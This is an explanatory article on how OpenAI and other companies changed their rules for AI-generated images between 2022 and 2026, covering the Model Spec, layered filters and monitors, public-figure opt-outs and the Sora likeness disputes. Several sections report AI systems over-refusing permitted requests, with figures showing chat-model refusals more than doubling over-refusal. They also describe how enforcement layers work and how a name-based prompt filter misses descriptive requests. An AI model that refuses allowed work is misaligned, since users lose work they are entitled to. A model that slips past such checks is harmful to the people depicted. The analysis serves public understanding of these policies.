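# How AI companies changed their rules for generated images, and what the changes show about who sets model behavior

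## What is a content policy for an image generator, and how is it enforced?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, or alters a picture that the user uploads. The technology reached a wide public in 2022, when OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, opened DALL·E 2 to users. The same year, Midjourney began selling images through the chat service Discord, and Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download and run at home. Microsoft later built OpenAI's models into its own products, Google added image generation to its Gemini assistant, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, added it to its chatbot Grok. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

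Each of these companies has a content policy, a set of rules on what its system may produce. The policies cover similar subjects, including real people, the styles of living artists, studio-owned characters, sex, violence, and hate symbols. Companies have rewritten them repeatedly since 2022, sometimes loosening them and sometimes tightening them within days of a scandal.

A written rule only takes effect if something blocks the images it prohibits. At more than half a billion images a day, no human staff could check each one first, so software does the blocking. Much of what users experience as "the policy" is therefore the behavior of that software.

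### Usage policies, the Model Spec and system cards

OpenAI's rules are the easiest to take apart, because the company publishes them in separate documents for separate purposes.

Usage policies govern what users do. OpenAI bans "use of someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice", where a likeness is a recognizable depiction of a real person. The full wording, which the website Practice Source reproduces, limits the ban to use without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This limit matters a good deal for public figures, because it leaves out crude cartoons that nobody would mistake for the real thing. OpenAI's plain-language guide *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) is stricter about uploads and forbids users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Such rules give OpenAI grounds to act against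 a user but do not by themselves change what a model draws.

The Model Spec, first published in 2024, is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. It covers which instructions they should follow, what they should do when instructions conflict, and what they should decline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually written for the present to three months ahead, rather than a claim about what the models already do. It also says that the Spec covers only the model, not monitoring, policy enforcement or other parts of the product.

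OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that the "Stay in bounds" section of the 2025 version was intended to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. Even if it does, it does not list every reason an image may fail to appear, because a filter outside the model can block a picture that the model would have drawn.

A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its risks, tests and safeguards. It is the only one of these documents in which OpenAI reports results, and it also contains some specific image rules. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that its new ChatGPT image model would refuse to imitate living artists. A card describes a system at launch, and the safeguards can change soon afterward. OpenAI collects its cards on a page called *Deployment safety*, which now includes one for Images 2.6.

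### Hard rules and defaults

The Model Spec centers on what OpenAI calls the chain of command. Instructions to a model can come from OpenAI, a developer (someone who builds the model into a product) or a user. Every rule in the Spec and every instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

The highest-level rules are hard rules, which neither users nor developers can switch off. OpenAI's March 2026 account describes them as mostly prohibitions on behavior that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the chain of command. For example, if a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should not help, however the user phrases the request.

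A larger set of behavioral defaults ranks below them and applies unless a user or developer tells the model otherwise. For example, the Spec has a default against abuse, but a user who asks for a roast should get one. Tone and style can shift during a conversation without anyone asking, while a user has to give an explicit instruction to override truthfulness and objectivity.

Image generators constantly use defaults to fill in details that prompts leave out. A prompt for "a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age or skin color, but the model still has to draw someone. Users who specify these details should get what they asked for.

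OpenAI has since reorganized the Model Spec around five values, as it announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and judged the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He did find that OpenAI had moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from the highest level to a level at which users can override it. The rule doesn't concern images, and the change may have no practical effect, but it illustrates that OpenAI decides which rules users can override.

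In the Spec, a rule that users cannot override is the opposite of a default. In a looser sense it is also a default, because someone at the company chose it and could have chosen another. For example, OpenAI used technical measures in its DALL·E systems intended to prevent any image of a public figure, including politicians. In March 2025 it began to allow images of adult public figures. Users had no setting to change; they typed the same words and got a different result. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behavior at OpenAI, described the launch that week as a move "from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach". A blanket refusal declines every request in a category, whatever its purpose. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025) wrote about dropping blanket refusals as a decision that people at the company had made.

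The same 2025 rule sets a second default. OpenAI allows images of public figures unless they opt out. Under an opt-in rule, it would block those images until the person agreed. Most people never fill in either kind of form, so whoever chooses between opt-out and opt-in decides most cases in advance.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user types "draw the president as a clown" into ChatGPT.

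The company made its first decision about that picture long before the request, when it chose the model's training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes filtering the data to reduce personal information, and using classifiers to exclude or reduce harmful and sensitive material. A classifier is a separate model that sorts prompts or images into allowed and disallowed. If a company removed every photograph of the president at this stage, the user would get a picture of a generic man in greasepaint, with no notice of a refusal. Filtering the data is imprecise, and a company cannot undo it without more training. It is also the only safeguard that stays inside a model like Stable Diffusion after download, because people who run a model on their own machines can remove the filters around it, though they can also train it further on the missing pictures.

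The prompt then goes to the chat model, the part of ChatGPT that reads and writes text. OpenAI's March 2025 card calls it the first line of defense because it can decline to start the image tool. The chat model has access to the whole conversation, and it can explain a refusal or suggest something else. OpenAI has changed this stage more than once. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, safety classifiers check requests before they reach the image model. By September, OpenAI had replaced them with checks based on language models. The clown request should pass, since OpenAI gave satire and political speech among its reasons for allowing public figures, but it should fail if the president has opted out or if the user has just said the picture is for a fake news report.

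Once the request reaches the image tool, a monitor checks the text again, along with any picture the user has attached. The monitor is another model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies using both text and images. If it finds a violation in the input, the system doesn't generate an image. The September 2026 system also analyzes the prompt and the upload together to catch malicious edits. For example, a photograph of a classmate and the words "put him in handcuffs outside a courthouse" are each harmless alone, but together they may be an attempt to damage his reputation.

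Next, the model generates the image, and this step can also enforce part of the policy. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it produces a picture. OpenAI trained that mode to respond to a violating request with a safe image instead of the one the user wanted. The user may not notice the substitution.

Finally, the monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. It can still block the clown image, because OpenAI's usage policies prohibit deceptive political imagery of real people. A drawing with a red nose is much easier to allow than what looks like a press photograph of a head of state in full makeup. An image that passes carries a record of its origin in its metadata and, since Images 2.5, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Content that passes may still face further rules where it is shared. On the public feed of Sora, a video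 app it has since closed, OpenAI took down some kinds of content, such as realistic graphic violence.

### The same rule in different layers

One written rule can produce different results depending on where the company enforces it, because each layer works on different material. If the rule bans depictions of the president, a prompt filter that looks for the name will miss a request that describes the hair, the suit and the podium instead, but a check on the finished image may recognize the face. The image check can also give different results for the same prompt, because the generator produces a different picture each time.

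Enforcement can make a rule broader than its wording. At the March 2025 launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children. To enforce this, the company used a classifier that estimates whether a photograph shows a child, and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier might also flag younger-looking adults.

Enforcement may also depend on how a request reaches the model. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *API Issue*, a developer complained that the API, which lets outside software call the model, rejected a request that always succeeded in ChatGPT, even with the moderation setting on "low". The developer had asked for six images and received only an error message. This is one person's report, and the developer could not tell whether the filter was stricter or the model was producing worse pictures. Users usually cannot see which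 layer a refusal came from.

### Two kinds of error

An enforcement system can fail by letting a violation through or by over-refusing, which means declining a request that the company's own policy allows. Both failures are defined by the written policy, not by what a user finds reasonable. When a DALL·E system refused to draw the president as a clown, the refusal was correct, even if the user found it silly, because OpenAI meant to block all public figures. After the policy changed in March 2025, the same refusal would be an over-refusal. Complaints about "censorship" by image generators often don't distinguish restrictive policies from over-refusals, although the first problem requires a new policy and the second a better filter.

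Adding layers of enforcement lets fewer violations through but blocks more allowed requests. Suppose three independent layers each stop 80 percent of violations and wrongly stop 2 percent of allowed requests. Together, they let through 0.8 percent of violations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and block nearly 6 percent of allowed requests (1 − 0.98³). In practice, both effects remain but are weaker, because a picture that gets past one filter will often get past the next. When OpenAI tested its March 2025 system with and without refusals by the chat model, the extra layer let fewer violations through and turned away more allowed requests.

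No setting removes both errors, so a company has to decide which is worse, and the answer can reasonably differ by subject. Wrongly editing a child's photograph could be much worse than wrongly blocking an adult's, which is why OpenAI tuned its age classifier as it did. Outsiders can judge such choices only if the company reports both errors. OpenAI did so in March 2025, but its image cards of April and September 2026 give figures for violations that got through and no matching figure for over-refusal.

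### The main changes, 2022 to 2026

- April 2022: OpenAI previews DALL·E 2 and blocks photorealistic faces of real people.
- September 2022: OpenAI starts to let DALL·E users upload and edit photographs of faces.
- November 2022: Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion 2.0, having filtered sexual images out of its training data.
- October 2023: OpenAI brings DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, with refusals for named public figures and living artists' styles.
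- January 2024: Microsoft tightens its Designer tool after sexual fakes of Taylor Swift spread online.
- February 2024: Google stops Gemini from drawing people after users post historically false pictures.
- March 2024: Midjourney blocks images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the US election.
- August 2024: xAI gives Grok an image generator with few limits on depicting politicians.
- March 2025: OpenAI allows adult public figures in ChatGPT images unless they opt out.
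- August 2025: xAI adds a "spicy" mode for sexualized content to its Grok Imagine tool.
- October 2025: OpenAI pauses Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complains, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025).
- October 2025: OpenAI issues new Sora 2 policies in response to studios, unions and talent agencies, according to MPR News (2025).
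- January 2026: xAI restricts Grok's editing of real people after users make it undress them.
- April 2026: OpenAI withdraws Sora, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).
- October 2026: OpenAI reorganizes the Model Spec around five values.

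## Why did OpenAI replace blanket refusals with narrower rules in 2025?

When OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a small group of testers in April 2022, it asked them not to make or share images "that are not G-rated or that could cause harm". G is the American film rating for all ages. *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide*, by two early fans (rendo1 and luc, 2022), reproduces the policy. OpenAI's position was much more permissive by March 2025, when it put a new image model into ChatGPT. In a launch statement reproduced by the technology site BGR, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the tool shouldn't create offensive images unless the user wants them, "in which case within reason it does".

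OpenAI presented the change as a lesson from earlier launches. Some critics suspected the company was responding to competition from Grok or trying to please the new Trump administration. OpenAI's documents closely link the change to a company-wide shift away from refusals in February 2025. There is much less evidence about what caused that shift.

### What DALL·E refused, and why

The 2022 policy prohibited eleven categories of content. Several were predictable, such as hate, harassment and sexual content, but others included ordinary subjects. The political category covered politicians, ballot boxes and protests. The health category covered the treatment and prevention of disease, and people who were ill. Read literally, the policy banned a picture of a suffragette march for a history lesson and a poster about washing hands. It had no exception for education, news or satire.

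OpenAI treated the launch of DALL·E 2 as a trial, starting with a limited number of trusted users and letting in more as it gained confidence in its safety systems (OpenAI, *DALL·E 2* page). In May 2022 it planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week (Joanne Jang, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). OpenAI also gave specific reasons for some of its refusals. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* cites the risk of deceptive images as the reason for blocking public figures, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) adds concerns about consent and misrepresentation.

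OpenAI's filters were stricter than its policy. In the help page *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had built the filter to err on the side of caution and that the filter would occasionally flag innocent prompts. Suspensions were automatic, and a human reviewed them afterward. In the forum thread *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations*, one user reported a warning for requesting "brighter colors and more details for the character and weapon" and said they now avoided anything with weapons. DALL·E 3 had similar problems. In another thread, *Worried about being banned*, a developer wrote that the prompt "cross-stitch giraffe" failed every time.

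These are anecdotes, but OpenAI's early figures also suggest that most of its filter's flags were mistaken. Jang reported that the company had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those flags. Confirmed violations therefore came to fewer than two in 10,000 of those images. The low rate is weak evidence that strict rules were unnecessary, because the users were a small, selected group and the figure leaves out every image that the filters had already stopped.

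OpenAI began to narrow some rules almost at once. It had asked the first DALL·E testers not to share any realistic faces, but it dropped that request in June 2022 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*). Its announcement, *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, said it could do so because its software would now reject uploads containing realistic faces and any attempt to depict a public figure. Previously, the software had blocked only attempts to depict prominent politicians.

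The company had made a similar change to its training data filters. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes training two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy made less explicit content, as intended, but the filtering also created or amplified bias against some demographic groups. One cause is that women appear disproportionately in sexual images, so a broad filter for those images removes many pictures of women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI therefore loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and relied on specific ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualization. The 2025 change followed the same reasoning on a larger scale, about 18 months later.

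### Jang's argument

Jang, who by 2025 led OpenAI's work on model behavior, gave the company's fullest explanation of the new rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*.

She starts by arguing that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, because after every launch users found uses that the staff had never imagined or that seemed obvious only in hindsight. Someone who bans a whole category in advance therefore bans many things they haven't thought about. This seems to me a sound argument against sweeping bans, and the hand-washing poster is a fair example.

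Under Jang's replacement standard, "real-world harm", someone at OpenAI still has to decide what counts as harm. She describes staff asking themselves whether their discomfort with a request came from personal taste or from a real risk. They decided, for example, that a request to make someone in a picture heavier was not offensive in itself. Other rules are hard to derive from harm at all. At launch OpenAI generally allowed violence in fictional and artistic images but tried to block erotic ones. Neither harms an invented character, so the distinction must rest on something else, such as social norms or the company's reputation.

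People can also disagree about what counts as harm when an image shows a real person. In an article for the Australian university UTS (2025), the researcher Kieran Lindsay described a cartoon that the White House published during the craze for images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. It showed an official detaining a crying woman, supposedly an illegal immigrant. The 2022 policy prohibited images of "the suffering or humiliation of others". Under a harm standard, OpenAI would have to decide whether such a picture abuses the woman or is political speech.

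Jang presented the opt-out list as a way to avoid judging who was "important enough" for protection. The list spares staff that judgment, but OpenAI still chose the default. Lindsay noted that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could.

Jang recalls colleagues asking whether anyone needs better memes when the same memes could hurt people. She considers the question unfair because it requires people to justify an everyday benefit against a hypothetical worst case. Most tools, even pencils, would fail that test. Small benefits to hundreds of millions of people can also outweigh a rare harm.

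Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on how rare and how bad the harms are, and Jang gives no estimate of either. Adding up benefits and harms also obscures that they fall on different people, as when a user enjoys a joke image that humiliates the person in it. Some of the worst cases had already happened, including the sexual fakes of Taylor Swift that spread online in 2024. OpenAI kept strong safeguards against such images, so it applied Jang's argument mostly to milder content, where the argument is most convincing.

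Her third point is that the harm done by refusals is easy to miss, because people see and complain about a cruel image but have nothing to look at when a model refuses to make a harmless one. Jang mentions the phrase "invisible graveyards", which critics of drug regulators use for patients who die while a treatment awaits approval, though she finds it too morbid for this subject. The user who stopped asking for weapons is a good example, since no log of refusals would include the pictures he never requested. The bias in OpenAI's filtered data is another, because OpenAI had to run an experiment to find it.

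But harm can be just as hard to see. OpenAI acknowledged in its March 2025 system card that some bullying would be apparent only to its target. The argument that a rule has unseen downsides would also count against any other rule, including the ones OpenAI kept, unless someone measures the downsides of both refusing and allowing images.

### Did better tools make narrower rules possible?

Jang credits "more precise technical levers" for part of the change. DALL·E 3 relied partly on lists of blocked words, which can't distinguish a swastika in a history lesson from one on a recruiting poster. Such lists also miss what OpenAI called visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood. A model that checks the whole request and the finished picture can, in principle, block fewer acceptable images and allow fewer prohibited ones.

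While developing DALL·E 3, OpenAI engineers improved its filter for sexual images by cleaning the training data and training the filter to detect small offensive areas within a larger picture. On one test set, the false alarm rate fell from 22.3 percent to 10.4 percent, while the share of sexual images the filter caught barely changed. On images from early users, the share it caught rose from 73.5 percent to 93.9 percent.

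The results for the 2025 model are more mixed. The table gives the rates from OpenAI's tests with and without refusals by the chat model. The filters on prompts and finished images ran in both sets of tests.

| Test | Violations let through, without → with chat refusals | Over-refusals, without → with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resembling real use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |
| Attacks by outside testers, all subjects | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
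| Attacks by outside testers, violent, abusive or hateful images | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |

Over-refusal was rare on prompts resembling real use, which supports Jang. The 7 percent violation rate applies to these prompts, which came from sensitive categories, and not to all ChatGPT images. In the tests by outside attackers, the chat model modestly reduced violations but more than doubled over-refusal. About a fifth of allowed requests for violent, abusive and hateful images failed, although OpenAI said it was being more permissive in this area than with DALL·E.

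That looks like a poor trade unless the extra violations it stopped were serious. The percentages don't measure severity, since they count a slightly too gory cartoon the same as extremist propaganda. OpenAI also published no comparable over-refusal rate for DALL·E 3, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement for users came from better tools and how much from allowing more.

### The exception for minors

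Jang makes one exception, writing that OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved people under 18. One result was a blanket ban on editing uploaded photographs of children. The classifier that enforced it recognized 97 percent of the children in OpenAI's test, but about one in five of the images it labeled as showing a child did not show one. A parent who wanted to remove a stranger from a photo of their child at the beach would get the same refusal as someone with harmful intentions.

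There is a good case for this, because a sexualized image of a child is a grave harm and nobody can reliably withdraw it once it spreads. But the parent's lost photo is the kind of small, invisible downside that Jang wants her colleagues to take seriously elsewhere. Her argument therefore applies to blanket refusals only where mistakes are tolerable, and OpenAI's staff still have to decide where that is.

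### Revising the rules after launch

OpenAI has responded to the worry that its rules might be wrong by saying it can change them. Jang expected the policies to change and wrote that updating them after feedback "isn't failure; that's the point of iterative deployment". Altman promised to "observe how it goes and listen to society". In its current *Usage Policies*, OpenAI similarly commits to revising rules that prove too restrictive or protect users too little.

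OpenAI had used much the same language in 2022, but it released DALL·E 2 more gradually. It started with strict rules and a few users, then loosened the rules and admitted more people as it learned. In 2025 it loosened the rules first and learned from everyone at once. Lindsay cited a claim that a million people signed up to ChatGPT in a single hour after the launch. A mistake at that scale affects many more people before anyone corrects it than a mistake in a trial that adds 1,000 users a week.

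Changes to the rules also depend on who complains. Users notice when a model refuses them, and they can post on a forum, write to support or switch to a competitor. People depicted in an image may never learn that it exists. It is also unclear how OpenAI would listen to "society". For the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and the proposed rules. OpenAI wrote that these studies had directly informed some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

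OpenAI has broadly kept to this approach since then. In its September 2026 system card, it reported that it had moved from matching images against a list of prohibited categories toward judging the risk of actual harm. This should reduce needless refusals, but it also gives more weight to the company's own judgment of what is harmful.

### Approval and criticism

Many users were delighted. Windows Central's *I love ChatGPT 4o's unhinged image generation capabilities* described people who enjoyed the apparent lack of restrictions on images of celebrities but worried that OpenAI would soon reimpose them. Altman's promise to watch how things went did little to reassure them.

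The software developer Simon Willison approved of the change for a more principled reason. In a blog post with the same title as Jang's essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, he recalled that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it felt as if San Francisco's cultural values, many of which he shares, "were being pushed on the entire world". He thought the growing number of organizations making models had already ended that dominance by 2025, but he still found it reassuring that the leading lab was relaxing its rules.

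Critics objected to OpenAI's priorities as well as the risks. In *OpenAI Has Improved Its Image Gen*, the education writer Leon Furze (2025) was impressed by the model's consistency and control of text, but complained that Altman had chosen to talk about "offensive" images instead. Lindsay worried that a more powerful, easier-to-use and less censored tool would make deepfakes worse.

Jang expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards, and said this didn't do justice to the team's research and debates. But a team can debate carefully and still lower its standards. OpenAI acknowledged that it was allowing more kinds of images. Whether this made people less safe depends on how much harm the newly allowed images caused, and neither Jang nor her critics had evidence of that in the week of the launch.

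### The Model Spec, Grok and Trump

The new image rules applied a policy that OpenAI had already adopted for text. On February 12, 2025, six weeks before the image launch, the company revised its Model Spec to embrace "intellectual freedom", which it defined as using AI to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. Under the revision, no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. Altman cited the Spec in his launch statement, and OpenAI cited it in the system card as the reason for maximizing creative freedom.

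That policy is harder to justify for images than for text. Readers can judge a written argument about whether a politician is corrupt, but a realistic picture of him taking a bribe looks like proof. Jang called images "visceral" and wrote that the team felt a heavier responsibility for them than for other launches. She did not explain why this greater impact should lead to a more permissive policy.

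The Spec is also an incomplete explanation, because OpenAI had revised it six weeks earlier and that revision needs explaining too. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that there was "likely more to the story" than an evolution in the company's thinking.

Competition from Grok may have been one reason. xAI had launched Grok's permissive image generator seven months earlier, and by the time OpenAI changed its rules, Grok placed almost no restrictions on images. Competition is a plausible incentive because a user who gets a refusal from one chatbot can try another. In 2022, a commenter in the OpenAI forum thread about *New DALL-E content sharing policy* had predicted that competitors would undercut the "responsible AI" movement. But OpenAI did not fully match Grok, since it still refused requests for erotic images and the styles of living artists.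 Not every competitor gave OpenAI a reason to loosen its rules, either, as Windows Central's users found ChatGPT more lenient than Microsoft's Copilot. Neither Jang nor Altman mentioned Grok in explaining the change, although companies rarely say publicly that they changed a rule because of a competitor.

The other possible reason was politics. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Spec revision, and his allies accused technology companies of censoring conservatives. *Model Specs*, an article on the German technology site Heise, described the revision as fitting Silicon Valley's efforts to get close to Trump. It also pointed out that OpenAI's promise to keep guarding against "real" harm implies that some of the harm the company had guarded against before was not real. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive" situations*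 argued that rolling back protections is a political stance, however neutral the company's language. Lindsay reported that Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, had written to AI companies asking for any correspondence suggesting that the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their products. Jordan's letters came after the February revision, so they can't have caused it, but they show the kind of pressure that a company might have anticipated.

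OpenAI had reason to care about political pressure, because one of its stated aims in the Model Spec was to maintain its "license to operate", which a hostile government could threaten. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* described feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum and new tests for political bias. This evidence establishes a motive and suggestive timing, but it is weaker than a record of the decision itself. OpenAI had also begun moving toward narrower rules before Trump's return. It loosened its broad data filters in 2023 and published the first Model Spec in May 2024, six months before the election.

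## How did the rules on depicting public figures change?

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had opposite rules on living celebrities in its two main visual products. ChatGPT would draw an adult public figure unless that person objected, but OpenAI meant its video generator, Sora 2, to show a living person only with that person's agreement. Neither rule dealt well with the dead. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025), the families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. complained to OpenAI about Sora. Among other companies, Midjourney banned pictures of particular leaders, while xAI hardly restricted such pictures.

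### From a block to an opt-out list

OpenAI's block on public figures in DALL·E was easy to explain, but it applied equally to a pupil who wanted a picture of Winston Churchill for a history project and someone who wanted to fake a politician's arrest. When OpenAI dropped the block in March 2025, it said the change opened up uses in "educational, historical, satirical and political speech". OpenAI chose one rule for all of these uses, although they raise different problems. Churchill is long dead, and his picture in a school project harms nobody, whereas satire usually targets a living person who would rather not be depicted.

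OpenAI gave public figures the same protections as people in photographs that users upload for editing, so it still tried to block images that broke its policies on violence, hate or erotic content. A user could ask for a picture of a senator working in a bakery, for example, but not of the senator undressed. OpenAI also tried to block any photorealistic images of public figures under 18.

OpenAI had also described its rules to lawmakers in much stricter terms. In a letter to US senators after the first version of Sora launched in December 2024, Chan Park, the company's head of policy for the US and Canada, referred to policies that "prohibit the use of someone's likeness without their permission". Read literally, that would make an opt-out list unnecessary, because everyone on it would already be protected. The passage was mainly about non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude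 images of a real person made or shared without their consent, so Park may not have had cartoons of presidents in mind. But a senator who relied on the letter would have misunderstood what ChatGPT allowed from March 2025.

On launch day, Simon Willison wondered in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* whether there would be "a stampede of public figures" to opt out. There was little sign of this two weeks later, when Kieran Lindsay's UTS article described a flood of generated images of public figures, with few apparent restrictions. OpenAI's image system cards of April and September 2026 don't report how many people have opted out.

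One independent test suggests that ChatGPT's image tool was stricter in practice than OpenAI's written rule. Later in 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that ChatGPT's image tool allowed about half of them. Under the written rule, it should have drawn every adult who had not opted out, as long as the protest scene broke no other rule. Perhaps several of the fifteen had opted out, or perhaps OpenAI's filters treated images of some politicians at a protest as too sensitive. The tool may also have refused requests that it should have allowed. The test results don't show which explanation is correct, and a user who got the same refusal couldn't tell either.

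### What OpenAI allows in late 2026

OpenAI's current Usage Policies, which took effect on November 20, 2026, mention neither public figures nor an opt-out. The most relevant rule bans deceptive use of a person's likeness without their consent. The policies also prohibit impersonation, defamation, harassment, political campaigning and election interference. They appear to allow a caricature of a finance minister asleep on a pile of money, but they prohibit a convincing fake photograph of her accepting a bribe.

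In a guide dated July 22, 2025, OpenAI linked to the opt-out form for public figures who did not want ChatGPT to depict them. The 2026 system cards don't mention the form, so it is unclear from them whether public figures can still use it.

The July 2025 guide also treats typed prompts differently from uploaded photographs. A user who types "the prime minister on a horse" needs no permission, but a user who uploads a press photograph of the same prime minister and asks ChatGPT to add a horse needs the prime minister's explicit consent. This is odd, because the two pictures could look almost identical, but the rule roughly separates public figures from private people without anyone at OpenAI having to decide who is famous. A model can draw a person from a name alone only if its training data contained enough pictures of that person, which in practice means that the person is famous. Users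 have to upload photographs to depict anyone else, including classmates and former partners.

The 2026 system cards have caused a different uncertainty. In both April and September, OpenAI warned that its more realistic models could allow more convincing deepfakes, "including political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people", and added that such images violate its usage policies. This probably applies only to deceptive images, because the sentence is about deepfakes and deception is the deciding factor in the usage policies. But it could also be read as a ban on all political pictures of real people, which would reverse the 2025 rule. Under either reading, the emphasis has shifted, because the 2026 cards mention real people only as potential victims, whereas in 2025 OpenAI presented pictures of public figures as an opportunity for education and satire as well as a risk.

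OpenAI's own tests suggest that it enforces its political rules well. In September 2026, the company ran prompts designed to produce prohibited images. About 90 percent of the political prompts produced an acceptable picture, the system blocked most of the rest, and fewer than 1 percent produced a prohibited image that a user would have seen.

In an outside test the following month, OpenAI's new generator made images conveying false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80 percent of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had tested DALL·E after Grok gained an image generator in 2024, and got images that could support false news stories from only 2 of 20 prompts. The two tests covered different subjects, so the rise from 10 to 80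 percent does not cleanly measure the effect of the rule change, but one would expect a rise after OpenAI stopped blocking public figures.

The gap between OpenAI's figure and NewsGuard's could come from different prompts or different definitions of failure. OpenAI counts violations of its own policy, while NewsGuard counts pictures that spread a falsehood. If OpenAI allows fake, embarrassing pictures of candidates, the figures could both be right, and the policy is much looser than the system cards suggest. If it prohibits them, its safeguards failed to block a great many of these pictures.

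OpenAI has since tried a compromise between drawing the requested picture and refusing. In an October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that requests for images of election interference, or images that might discourage voting, would now produce cartoon-like illustrations instead of photorealistic ones. It wanted to keep people from mistaking an imagined scene for evidence while preserving "room for illustrations and social commentary". It continued to ban mass-produced campaign messages, including images, for or against a candidate.

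The switch seems to have worked. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round, but in October it consistently answered election fraud prompts with cartoons. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, retested six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.

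This rule covers scenes about elections, not public figures in general. In *Feature Request* (tong-118), a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for something similar for artists. The user wanted OpenAI to judge traditional fine art of public figures differently from photorealistic pictures, because a painting is less likely to deceive anyone. A moderator called the distinction interesting and logged it as a feature request. A forum reply isn't policy, but it is strange that the moderator treated painted portraits of public figures as a possible future improvement when OpenAI had announced in March 2025 that it was no longer blocking public figures at all.

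### The Sora 2 dispute

OpenAI launched Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, with an app for posting and watching generated videos. Living people could opt in to being depicted by making an AI version of themselves, through a feature first called cameo and later characters. Dead people could not opt in, but OpenAI let all users depict "historical figures".

Users quickly took advantage of this. Biometric Update, citing a report by the US broadcaster NPR, described lifelike videos of King stealing from a grocery store, and others of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain, Tupac Shakur, Michael Jackson and Malcolm X. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda wrote on Instagram that people were making "disgusting, over-processed hotdogs out of the lives of human beings", and King's daughter Bernice asked users to "please stop".

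In mid-October, OpenAI blocked videos of King after his estate complained (Michigan Public, *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*, 2025). In a joint statement with the estate, OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but wrote that "public figures and their families should ultimately have control" of such depictions (quoted in Graves, *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, 2025).

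This sentence ranks one interest above another without explaining why. It also applies to many people besides King. Taken literally, it gives control to living politicians and to the descendants of dead ones, including those whose ancestors did terrible things. OpenAI could reconcile it with the rule for ChatGPT images only by relying on the word "ultimately", since a public figure who can opt out does have the final say, even if many pictures have already appeared by then.

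The procedure was vague too. Representatives and estates could ask OpenAI to keep a person's likeness out of Sora, but Fortune (2025) found it unclear how the company would distinguish a public figure from a historical one. A company spokeswoman told TheWrap (*Protecting Your Likeness From AI*) that the right applied to public figures who were "recently deceased". OpenAI had blocked King, who had been dead for 57 years, while videos of the television painter Bob Ross, who died in 1995, and of Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, remained on the platform. Ross and Jackson had died more recently than King, but King had a well-known estate that had complained.

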